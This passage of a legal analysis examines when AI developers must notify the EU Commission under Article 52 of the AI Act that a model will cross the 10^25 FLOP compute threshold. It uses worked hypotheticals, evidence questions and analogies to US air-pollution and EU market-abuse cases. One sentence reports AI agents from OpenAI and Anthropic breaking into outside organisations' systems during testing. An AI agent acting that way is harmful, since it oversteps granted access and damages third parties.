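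Article 52 does not say that providers must monitor their training compute. The Commission infers that duty from the duty to notify, so a provider that never checks its compute commits no breach as long as the model stays below the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold and the provider doesn't notice, its failure to notify is a breach, and the lack of monitoring makes it easier to call that breach negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

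Law firms tend to present monitoring compute as a separate duty. Quinn Emanuel lists it among the Act's "onerous obligations", along with keeping precise records. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) advises developers to monitor actual and estimated training compute and adjust their compliance work accordingly.

Part of the duty does have a binding basis. Erben and colleagues point out that Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training, whether or not the model has systemic risk. According to the European Commission, they must keep this documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. But the requirement covers only compute already used, not forecasts. Providers of open-source models below the threshold are also generally exempt from the requirement, so an open-source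 developer at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP may have only the non-binding guidelines to follow.

The Commission doesn't say how often to update the forecast. A practical approach is to turn the threshold into a limit that engineers can use. The hypothetical developer has set aside 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, so the most it can pre-train on without reaching the threshold is:

(10^25 − 1.2 × 10^24) / (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 20.95 × 10^12 tokens

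Any plan for more than about 20.95 trillion tokens requires a notice. Once pre-training has ended at 20 trillion tokens, everything that follows can use up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total without requiring a notice. The team has to recalculate this limit if it changes another part of the plan.

### Longer pre-training

Suppose the developer starts pre-training on Monday 11 January 2027. On Monday 25 January, the team decides to train on 22 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion:

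6 × (70 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) + 1.2 × 10^24 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer now has a settled plan to train past the threshold. Under the more cautious way of counting the two weeks, its notice is due by 8 February, when the run is still in pre-training and has used about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

If post-training follows immediately and runs at the same speed, the running total passes 10^25 on 15 February and training ends on 17 February. If only the running total could trigger the duty, the developer could wait until 1 March to notify the regulator, 12 days after finishing the model. The forecast trigger brings the deadline forward by three weeks.

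The notice period might start even earlier under the Commission's looser test. If engineers proposed the extension on 18 January and management usually approves such requests, the developer could arguably foresee that it would cross the threshold a week before it decided to extend the run. The notice would then be due on 1 February.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Now suppose pre-training ends at 20 trillion tokens, as planned, and post-training begins on 10 February. Two days later the model's scores are still rising, so the team doubles its post-training compute to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the expected total to 1.08 × 10^25.

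The running total still passes the threshold on 15 February and training ends on 18 February, but the notice is not due until 26 February. The forecast trigger now brings the deadline forward by only three days, and the Commission may not hear of the model until after training has finished. The requirement to notify "without delay" matters more here, since the developer needs little time to add one number to its existing estimate.

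A late extension also leaves the developer little time to prepare for its safety duties, which begin when training compute crosses the threshold, regardless of when the notice is due. In this case it would have three days. A developer this close to the threshold would do well to prepare before deciding whether to extend the run.

Often the team makes no single decision to extend, because it intends to continue reinforcement learning until it stops helping. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider could be required to notify when it commits to a training regime that it projects will exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame". Under a one-week version of this test, the hypothetical team would have to notify if on 12 February it committed its whole cluster to another week of reinforcement learning. The Commission hasn't adopted such a test or set a time-frame.

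### Merging another model's weights

Developers can combine two models with the same design by averaging their parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total training compute includes the compute used to train both original models.

Suppose the developer finishes its model at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It also trains a programming version from the same pre-trained base, which takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. On Wednesday 10 March, the team merges the two versions, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

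Averaging the parameters takes almost no compute, so the total crosses the threshold in a single step. If the team decides on the merger and carries it out the same day, the forecast and the running total both start the notice period that day. The notice is due by 24 March, and the Commission gets no advance warning.

That calculation counts the shared pre-training once. The Commission doesn't say whether this is right, but it seems better because the chips performed those operations only once. Adding the two models' separate totals would count the pre-training twice and give 1.86 × 10^25 FLOP. If the programming version had taken only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP with the pre-training counted once, which is below the threshold, and 1.83 × 10^25 FLOP with it counted twice, which is above.

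### Training after release

The European Commission treats a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so calling a release "version 2" doesn't reset the training compute total. A provider that relied on recital 111 to stop counting compute at release would depart from the Commission's guidelines.

Suppose the developer releases its original model on 1 April 2027 with a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On 10 May it approves three updates of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP each, for July, October and January. The third would bring the total to 1.005 × 10^25. If the developer has committed to all three updates, the notice is due by 24 May, more than seven months before the total crosses the threshold. If it decides on each update separately, it may not have to notify until it commits to the third.

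| Change | Plan settled | Notice due on the forecast | Running total passes 10^25 | Notice due on the running total alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion tokens | 25 January 2027 | 8 February 2027 | 15 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Post-training doubled | 12 February 2027 | 26 February 2027 | 15 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Two versions merged | 10 March 2027 | 24 March 2027 | 10 March 2027 | 24 March 2027 |
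| Three updates after release | 10 May 2027 | 24 May 2027 | 10 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 |

Compute is harder to count when versions branch off from each other. Suppose the developer sells a chat version and a programming version, each of which adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to the same pre-trained base. Each version has a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But if they are one model, as the Commission says, the total could be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

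The Commission's rule on what to count supports the lower figure, because it covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and training the programming version doesn't improve the chat version. Its broad definition of a model supports the higher figure, under which a company that makes many specialised versions from one base could exceed the threshold even if no single version does.

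### When a notified model stays below the threshold

A developer may also cut its training plan after notifying the Commission. Suppose it notifies the Commission on 8 February that its 22-trillion-token plan will take 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The next day, pre-training reaches 20 trillion tokens, and the team decides the model is good enough and drops the remaining 2 trillion. The final total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

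The notice was correct when the developer sent it, and nothing in Article 52 penalises a provider for reporting a plan that it later changes. The compute presumption never applies to the model, so it doesn't trigger the safety duties. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it doesn't expect providers of models below the threshold to comply with those duties unless it has designated the model. The AI Office still has a notice about a model that was expected to cross the threshold.

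Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing or correcting a notice. The European Commission's list of documents to submit through EU SEND includes notifications, requests for reassessment and incident reports, but no withdrawals or corrections. The Commission's FAQ allows for new information after a notification, but in a passage about providers that contest their model's classification.

Article 52 has no rule on outdated or incorrect information in an ordinary notice, so a provider probably has no duty under that article to update one that was accurate when sent. Related procedures do have such rules. A provider must notify again if the facts behind an accepted argument change substantially. Under Article 6 of the 2026 regulation on enforcement proceedings, the European Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information".

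Telling the AI Office would still be sensible, because it might otherwise prepare to assess the model or suspect that the provider crossed the threshold and stopped communicating. A short message with the final compute total, how it was calculated and why the plan changed should be enough. A provider that is still training may prefer to call this an update rather than a withdrawal, because if it withdraws the notice and then revives the longer plan, it will probably have to notify again within two weeks.

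Corrections can also matter when the total rises. If a developer reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later plans to use 3 × 10^25, Article 52 doesn't clearly require it to send the new figure. But if the developer is contesting the model's classification, the old figure could mislead the Commission, which considers how far the total exceeds the threshold.

### Abandoned runs

If the developer cancels the run, it has no finished model to release and no reason to expect its training compute to cross the threshold. Under the EU duty, the same applies if it finishes the model but no longer plans to place it on the EU market. Neither case has its own procedure for withdrawing a notification.

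Compute from an abandoned run can count toward a later run that starts from its saved weights. Suppose a developer stops a run after 20 days, having used 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and months later uses the saved weights to start a new run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new run is well below the threshold on its own, but under the guidelines the developer must include the compute used to produce the saved weights. This brings the expected total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

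If the developer notified the AI Office before the original run, it could argue that the old notice still covers the model, since both stages come from the same pre-training run. Sending a new notice would be safer, because the old one describes a different plan and the AI Office may have assumed that the project was over.

If the developer instead discards the weights and starts again from scratch, the new model's running total starts at zero. The abandoned run contributes only lessons for the staff, and the Commission allows providers to leave such compute out of the total. The developer may already know, however, that the new model will cross the threshold.

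### Can a provider breach the duty if the model never crosses?

Suppose the developer decides on 25 January to extend training to 22 trillion tokens but doesn't notify the Commission by 8 February. On 9 February it cancels the extension, and training finishes at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on how one reads Article 52(1).

On the settled-plan reading, the duty arose on 25 January and the developer missed the deadline. Changing the plan afterwards doesn't undo that, because the AI Office was supposed to receive early warning of a likely crossing, and the developer planned to cross the threshold for two weeks before the change.

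The opening words of Article 52(1) support the developer. The duty applies "where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition" for high-impact capabilities, and this model never reached the threshold for the presumption. One could read those words as limiting the duty to models that eventually meet the condition, with the reference to knowledge setting the deadline for those models. A developer that missed the 8 February deadline and crossed the threshold on 15 February would then be late, while one that stopped below the threshold would have no duty to notify.

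This reading gives the forecast trigger some effect and avoids punishing a developer over a model that never crossed the threshold. But as with the strict reading of "known", the developer cannot tell on 8 February whether a notice is legally due. A developer that intends to cross the threshold would still have to notify on time to be safe.

The settled-plan reading still fits the law's early-warning purpose better, but a fine seems unlikely in this case. In its guidelines, the European Commission mentions fines for failing to notify it of a model "meeting the condition", but doesn't address a model that never meets it. The Commission's AI Office also prefers to start with dialogue, and the developer would have a good argument that the missing notice did little harm.

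If the omission was a breach, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine under the 2026 regulation, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. For a continuing breach, the five years start on the day the conduct ends. In this example, that would probably be no later than 9 February 2027, when the developer dropped the extension. If the model had crossed the threshold without a notice, the breach would arguably continue until the developer sent one, and the five years would start only then.

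Some steps by the Commission, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the period. The total can't normally exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the EU courts.

### Planning in small steps

A developer could delay its notice by never settling on a plan that crosses the threshold. For example, a team might privately expect to train on 21.2 trillion tokens but approve only 0.3 trillion more at a time.

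| Date of approval | Approved tokens | Forecast total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | 20.3 trillion | 9.73 × 10^24 |
| 25 January | 20.6 trillion | 9.85 × 10^24 |
| 1 February | 20.9 trillion | 9.98 × 10^24 |
| 8 February | 21.2 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 |

If only approved plans counted, splitting the decision on the extension would let the developer delay the notice by three weeks. The notice would be due by 22 February, after training had ended, instead of 1 February, the deadline if the team had approved the full extension on 18 January.

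The guidelines partly prevent this, because the Commission tells providers to monitor *expected* compute, which can exceed the amount they have approved. If the team expects three more extensions, an honest forecast on 18 January includes them. The Commission also asks for an estimate of the cumulative total, so a developer can't leave out post-training merely because nobody has approved a budget for it.

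This is a weak point of the settled-plan reading. If "plan" meant only a formally approved plan, a company could control when it acquired knowledge by timing the approval. It makes more sense to include an informal decision that the team is already acting on. The Commission's foreseeability test goes further and could cover a pattern of extensions even if nobody had decided on the next one.

Many developers plan in small steps for ordinary reasons. They look at the latest results, check which chips are free and decide whether more training is worthwhile. Marin extended the training of its smallest model far beyond its early length in this way. The approvals in the table could come from such a team or from one that was hiding its real plan, depending on what the people involved expected on 18 January.

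The Commission learns little about those expectations through the monitoring duty. A provider below the threshold doesn't have to submit its revised forecasts, and the Commission sets no schedule for making them. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates, so a provider that follows the guidelines should have a record of each estimate. If the provider keeps poor records and the model stays below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission may never learn that it had reason to ask about the forecasts.

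The running total limits how long a developer can delay notifying the regulator. Once the total passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 February, the developer has until 1 March, however it split up its decisions. A fixed forecasting period, as Erben and colleagues suggest for continuous training, could require earlier notice. The developer might have to assume, for example, that training will continue at its current speed for as long as it has reserved the chips. The hypothetical developer booked its cluster for 60 days, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to notify before training began. But an honest developer that had booked the same chips as a reserve and stopped after 30 days would have to notify too.

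## How can a regulator show what a developer knew?

A developer settles its training plan internally, so the Commission would have to work out when it did so mostly from the company's own records. Logs can show when training compute crossed the threshold, but it is harder to prove that the developer expected this earlier, because its planning documents contain many options that it never adopted.

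### What the records prove

A compute budget shows how much training a company was ready to pay for. If the hypothetical developer set aside $15 million, it could buy about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, which looks like a plan to cross the threshold. But the budget also has to cover experiments, evaluations and failed runs, most of which don't count towards the threshold. If these take half as many chip-hours as the final training, roughly as they did for SmolLM3, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP is left for the model, which is below the threshold.

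Chip reservations and cloud contracts are hard to backdate, because another company holds a copy. They prove how many chips the developer could use and when, but not what it used them for. If the developer splits its 60-day booking equally between two models, each gets 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and neither crosses the threshold. A small booking doesn't rule out a run above the threshold, since the developer may own other chips or extend the contract later. An extension bought in the middle of a run is often better evidence of what the developer knew than the original contract, especially if the order names the run.

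The run configuration is the file that tells the training software how large the model is, how many tokens to process per step and how many steps to take. For the hypothetical model, 16 million tokens per step and 1.25 million steps give the planned 20 trillion tokens. Teams usually keep this file in a version-control system, which logs who changed what and when, so it is probably the best single record of a pre-training plan. It can still be badly wrong. The configuration for Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had a placeholder of one billion steps. At the run's average number of tokens per step, that many steps would have taken about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, over 600 times the EU threshold.

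The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, helps show whether a configured training length was a plan or a placeholder. Many teams lower the rate gradually so that it nears zero at the planned end of training. If the rate is set to near zero at 22 trillion tokens, the team meant to train for that long. Other teams hold the rate constant until they decide to finish, so their configuration does not fix when training ends.

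The small-scale tests that precede a training run show which sizes the team considered. A test report recommending a design for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP proves that someone thought about crossing the threshold, but such reports often compare several budgets, and the company may have picked a smaller one. Trial runs of reinforcement learning can be stronger evidence. If scores were still rising steeply at the planned stopping point, the developer had reason to expect that it would want to continue training.

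Management approvals have a date and a signature, but they often come after the team has started acting on a decision. They may also set only a ceiling ("up to 10 million chip-hours") or depend on a condition, such as good results at 18 trillion tokens. Emails and chat messages supply some of what the approvals leave out, but they also contain boasts and guesses. An engineer who wrote in November that the model would "sail past 10^25" may have had no say in how much compute it would use.

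Training logs record the computation performed, so they are strong evidence of how much compute a developer had used at a given point and weaker evidence of how much it had expected to use. They can overstate the total because they include repeated steps and other work that providers need not count. They can also understate it by omitting compute the developer used months earlier to generate synthetic data on another cluster.

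### A late notice, reconstructed

Suppose the developer extends pre-training to 22 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, but notifies the Commission only on 1 March 2027. It says that it learned of the crossing from its logs on 15 February. The Commission then obtains these records:

| Date | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2026 | 60-day booking, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer could cross |
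| 14 December 2026 | Test report comparing 20 and 22 trillion tokens | It had considered a plan that would cross |
| 18 January 2027 | New configuration, with the learning rate nearing zero at 22 trillion | The team was acting on that plan |
| 25 January 2027 | Management approval for 22 trillion | The company had formally adopted it |
| 15 February 2027 | Log passing 10^25 FLOP | The model had crossed |

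The booking and the test report fit the developer's account, but the approval contradicts it. Notice was due by 8 February, so the developer was at least three weeks late. The configuration supports counting from an even earlier date, 18 January, which would make the notice four weeks late. The developer could reply that its engineers were only keeping an option open, but stopping at 20 trillion tokens would then have meant cutting short the schedule they had just set.

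The Commission might never see the January configuration. The Act sets no retention period for planning documents, and some companies delete chat messages after a few months. A non-EU provider's representative in the EU must generally keep the model's technical documentation for ten years after release, but that documentation doesn't have to include forecasts.

### What can the Commission demand?

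Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's formal powers as escalating, starting with requests for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. This power seems broad enough to cover contracts, configurations and minutes.

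Article 91 applies only to model providers, so the Commission can't use it to get a contract from a cloud company that doesn't provide models. The Commission can search offices in competition cases, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't give it that power, so providers choose which documents to hand over. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice may receive more requests, because the AI Office understands less about how they comply.

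EU competition law suggests some further limits. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand documents and factual answers but couldn't force a company to admit an infringement. If the same rule applies here, the Commission could ask for the configuration in use on 18 January, but perhaps couldn't ask when the developer knew that it had to notify. Advice from independent EU lawyers is also protected in competition investigations. The Court refused that protection to in-house lawyers' emails in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), so a memo from an in-house lawyer on whether a model would cross the threshold could become evidence.

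Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluation can reveal the model's abilities and perhaps its size, but the finished model doesn't contain a reliable count of its training tokens or a record of when someone chose that number.

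The Commission can designate an unnotified model without proving what the developer knew earlier, because designation depends on the model itself. It has had this power since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model that seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool. An employee who saw the configuration change could say when it happened, which an outside expert can't.

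### When does a company know what its employees know?

EU courts have long allowed fines against companies whose managers did not know of the infringement, though no court appears to have decided whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could fine a company for the actions of someone authorised to act for it, even if its principal managers knew nothing of the infringement. The Court took the same approach to data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), and extended it to anyone acting in the course of the company's business and on its behalf.

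By analogy, the knowledge of the team that sets the length of a training run should count as the company's, even if nobody has told the legal department. The case for attributing a junior engineer's private calculation to the company is weaker, because that engineer doesn't decide how long the run will be.

These rulings concern responsibility for what employees do, so they don't settle what happens when each employee knows only part of the relevant information. Suppose the pre-training team plans to use 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the post-training team plans to use 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.04 × 10^25, will cross the threshold, but nobody adds the two figures. The legal department uses the previous model's post-training figure, 3 × 10^23, and records a forecast of 8.7 × 10^24.

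This company can reasonably be said to know its total, since both figures are settled and adding them takes a few seconds. On a strict reading, the total has not "become known" until someone adds them. The Commission's non-binding foreseeability test avoids this problem.

It is even harder for a regulator to show what a developer knew about compute used by outside suppliers. A data company might generate synthetic text for the developer and keep its own count of the compute. The developer doesn't automatically learn that count, though it could ask for it in the contract.

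### Honest, careless and deliberate errors

Article 101 sets the same ceiling on fines for intentional and negligent infringements. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million, which is more than the hypothetical model's chip time would cost. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

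A developer that makes an honest forecasting error may not have broken the rules. If it asked every team for its plans and decided only later to extend post-training, its original forecast was wrong, but it had nothing to report until it made that decision.

The company whose teams never compared figures was careless. Before its training compute crosses the threshold, the word "negligently" in Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't strengthen the case against it much, because the Commission must still show that the duty to notify had arisen. Once the running total passes the threshold and two weeks go by without a notice, the infringement is clear. Ignorance of the law wouldn't help the company. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court held that a company can be at fault if it couldn't have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the rules.

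A regulator usually has to infer deliberate understatement from inconsistencies. Suppose the developer's compliance file gives a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while its capacity plan reserves the whole cluster for 38 days, enough for 1.06 × 10^25. The difference may be an ordinary buffer, since the lower total would take 34 days and four spare days are modest. Marin allowed 15 days of buffer for 80 days of training. The evidence would be much stronger if someone had told the post-training team to withhold its estimate until the run began, or had cut the forecast without a technical reason on the day the lawyers explained the threshold.

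A developer's record of forecasting compute for other models may also help. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors were independent, five in a row would all be too low about 3% of the time. Such a run would show that the forecasts were biased, but not that the developer underestimated on purpose, because teams that like their results tend to train for longer than planned.

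Lying about the forecast afterwards may be easier to punish than notifying late. Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and Cornelißen notes that this includes answers to a request for information. If the developer tells the Commission that it had no plan for 22 trillion tokens before 15 February, the approval of 25 January disproves this. The Commission wouldn't have to settle what "known" means, though it would still have to show intent or negligence. It is less clear whether the same provision covers a false figure in the original notice. The Commission could instead argue that such a notice lacks the information that Article 52(1) requires.

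### How confidential are early plans?

Competitors who saw a plan for an unreleased model would learn roughly how large the model will be and when to expect it. Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The Commission must also request only the data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once it is no longer needed. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that this protection applies to information it obtains when supervising general-purpose models.

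Confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can do with a plan, but they don't entitle a provider to withhold it. A provider can argue that a request is too broad, for instance if the Commission asks for its whole research roadmap to check the date of one run. Companies may still worry about leaks. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that an official found larger providers hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summaries of their training data. The Commission couldn't yet fine them at that time.

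### Enforcement since August 2026

No case about a late or missing notification appears to have become public by early December 2026. Under the European Commission's guidelines, fines are possible from 2 August 2026 for providers "not fully compliant on that date". A provider that missed the August 2025 deadline but notified within the following year therefore seems fairly safe from a fine, while one that still hadn't notified by then could be fined.

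In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the AI Office's first formal requests, which Mätzler dates to 24 August. The safety questions covered how developers protect models from theft, give outside evaluators access, handle outside safety recommendations and monitor models in use. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The interview doesn't mention training compute, though the questionnaires may. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, after which the company risks a fine for not answering.

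The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. The Office may therefore be discussing forecasts and notices with the largest developers in private, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence about whether they notify on time.

The EU AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems. It did so after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office might also send a request if a developer gave too little detail about a compute estimate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including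 how they had changed their safety practices.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Verification would take people as well as technology. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

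The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Since the incidents happened during testing, a court challenge could help settle whether the Act covers models before their release, which also matters for the early duty to notify.

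## How do other fields of law treat forecasts that prove wrong?

Courts and regulators in other fields mostly judge a forecast by how the company made it and what the company knew at the time. A wrong forecast is not in itself a breach. The fields differ on how likely an event must be before a company has to report it, and on whether a good outcome excuses a bad forecast. None of these rules binds AI developers. Courts have tested some of them, but no court appears to have ruled on the forecast trigger in Article 52 of the AI Act.

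### A power plant's projected emissions

Under the US Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution such as a power plant needs a permit, which requires modern pollution controls. An older plant is exempt until its operator alters it in a way that significantly increases emissions. An increase of 40 tons a year of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides counts as significant. The operator must get the permit before construction, so it has to forecast the plant's emissions after the change. The operator leaves out any increase in emissions that the plant could have produced before the change and that is unrelated to it, such as emissions from generating more electricity to meet growing demand.

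In 2010 DTE Energy spent 83 days and $65 million overhauling a coal-fired unit in Monroe, Michigan, according to Justia's case summary, *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). DTE forecast that yearly emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each roughly 100 times the increase that regulations treat as significant. It attributed the whole increase to growing demand and none to the project. It sent these figures to the state regulator the day before work began. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued, arguing that DTE had needed a permit. In the two years after the overhaul, emissions were lower than before.

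The trial court ruled for DTE because the EPA had sued before emissions rose. In 2013 the federal appeals court reversed by two votes to one. Judge Rogers wrote for the majority that the EPA could act before construction if an operator made no forecast or broke the rules for making one, for example by using a threshold of 400 tons instead of 40. But the EPA couldn't "second-guess" forecasts in general, because the rules let operators forecast, report and start building without approval. Dissenting in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, Batchelder (2013) argued that if the EPA can ask a court to stop construction because it disagrees with a forecast, operators in effect need prior approval.

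The trial court ruled for DTE again, and the case returned to the same three Sixth Circuit judges. In *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), DTE lost a second time, but each judge wrote a separate opinion. Judge Daughtrey's lead opinion held that the EPA could examine the substance of DTE's claim about demand. DTE had forecast an increase of 7,797 tons and subtracted all of it as demand growth, without giving evidence for the subtraction. Before the overhaul, breakdowns had kept the unit idle almost 20% of the time. The overhaul was meant to let it run at least 12 more days a year, so some of the forecast increase seemed to come from the overhaul.

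Batchelder still disagreed with the 2013 ruling but considered it binding, so voted against DTE. Rogers, who had written that ruling, dissented. Rogers thought DTE had made a forecast, considered the relevant information and given an explanation. In Rogers's view, the EPA merely interpreted the information differently, and the rules didn't say how much detail an explanation needed.

Lawyers disagree about what the two rulings establish. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, read the first as allowing challenges only on narrow procedural grounds. LexBlog's *Sixth Circuit Ruling Reinforces EPA's Ability to Initiate NSR Enforcement* (2017) reads the Daughtrey and Batchelder opinions together as giving the EPA broad authority to second-guess forecasts. Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, objects that the result rests on the reasoning of one judge. The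 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2017. That same month, the EPA backed away from much of the power it had just won, saying in a memorandum that it didn't intend to substitute its own judgement for an operator's forecast if the operator had followed the rules.

According to Daughtrey, all three judges accepted in 2017 that, under the first ruling, actual emissions had no bearing on whether DTE had made its forecast properly, so low emissions couldn't make up for a defective forecast. However, an operator that makes its forecast properly can still face fines and have to install the controls if the forecast proves too low.

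### Could the EU treat a compute forecast the same way?

A developer forecasting training compute could make a subtraction much like DTE's. Suppose it expects its cluster to perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, excludes 1.4 × 10^24 as research that doesn't count, and records a forecast of 9.6 × 10^24. The exclusion may be genuine, since the Commission's guidelines allow it for some research. But the model stays below the threshold only because of the exclusion, so a regulator would want to know which runs it covers and why. The developer would need evidence for the subtraction under Daughtrey's approach, while a brief explanation might be enough under Rogers's.

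The American rule on outcomes is harder to apply to Article 52. It would support punishing the developer in the earlier example that settled on a plan above the threshold, missed the notice deadline, and then dropped the plan. But US regulations require operators to make a forecast and set out the method, while Article 52 contains no separate duty to forecast. A careless estimate for a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP therefore isn't a breach by itself.

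Batchelder's objection is much weaker in the EU, where an AI developer that sends a notice can carry on training, so a dispute about its forecast needn't delay the run. In DTE's case, the EPA had asked the court to stop the construction project, and a permit would have required expensive equipment. DTE was spending $1.7 billion on pollution controls at Monroe.

The same difference weakens an incentive that the 2013 majority relied on. An operator has good reason to be cautious, because a forecast that is too low may force it to shut its plant a second time to fit the controls, which normally costs more than fitting them during the first project. A developer that forecasts too little compute can usually send its notice when the model crosses the threshold, at little extra cost, unless it should have known earlier that the model would cross it.

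The EPA also complained that DTE was holding down the unit's output to avoid needing a permit. The 2013 majority saw nothing wrong with this, because the law was meant to prevent increases in pollution. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could make a similar argument, and Article 52 doesn't prohibit stopping there. The developer's argument would be a little weaker, because compute only approximates the capabilities that concern the EU, while pollution is itself the harm.

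### Records for forecasts below the threshold

US air pollution law also has lighter duties for forecasts that fall below the main threshold. The table shows these duties for sulphur dioxide. Its last column applies the same proportions to the EU's compute threshold, but only as an illustration with no legal force.

| Forecast increase per year | Operator's duty | Equivalent compute forecast (FLOP) |
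|---|---|---|
| 40 tons or more | Get a permit | 10^25 or more |
| 20 to 40 tons | Report the forecast, then monitor emissions for at least five years | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Under 20 tons, but 20 or more including demand growth | Keep a record of the calculation | Under 5 × 10^24, but more with excluded compute |
| Under 20 tons either way | None | Under 5 × 10^24 either way |

The hypothetical developer that forecasts 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would be in the second row. It would have to report its forecast and keep monitoring, but not state that its model will cross the threshold. The AI Office would learn of near misses it can't currently see, but it would also receive notices about many models that never come close to 10^25 FLOP. A narrower band, perhaps starting at 8 × 10^24, would cover most honest forecasting errors with fewer notices.

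The record-keeping rule resulted from an earlier court case. In 2002 the EPA excused operators from keeping records if they saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase. Another appeals court asked in 2005 how the agency could check whether the operators had judged correctly. The EPA replied that it could always inspect plants and request information, but the court answered that "even inherent authority depends on evidence". The EPA then defined "reasonable possibility" using the numbers in the table.

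The same criticism applies to the AI Act, which lets the Commission request information but doesn't require providers to keep their forecasts. A binding rule to keep them would be easy to adapt from air pollution law, and most developers already produce the documents, so they would only have to stop deleting them.

### When did Daimler's chairman "reasonably" seem likely to leave?

EU market abuse law requires listed companies to publish inside information so that insiders can't profit from it. Inside information is precise, unpublished information that would probably move the company's share price. Information can be precise even if it concerns the future. Under the rules in force in 2005, an event counted if it "may reasonably be expected" to occur.

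The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in *Markus Geltl v Daimler AG* (2012). After the shareholders' meeting in April 2005, Jürgen Schrempp, chairman of the carmaker's management board, began thinking about leaving early. He told the chairman of the supervisory board on 17 May. By 10 July staff were drafting a press release, and on 18 July the two men agreed to propose the departure. A committee backed the proposal on the evening of 27 July, and the supervisory board approved it the next morning. Daimler then announced it, and the shares rose sharply. Markus Geltl and other investors who had sold before the announcement sued Daimler for disclosing the departure too late.

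A court in Stuttgart had found that the board's decision became likely enough only after the committee vote on 27 July. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether an event had to be highly probable, or whether a lower probability was enough if the effect on the share price would be large.

The Court rejected both options. It held that there must be "a realistic prospect" that the event will occur, judged on all the factors existing at the time, which excludes implausible events. It did not require a high probability, because that would let insiders exploit information about events that fell just short of the threshold. The Court gave no percentage, but a realistic prospect seems to include some events that are less likely than not.

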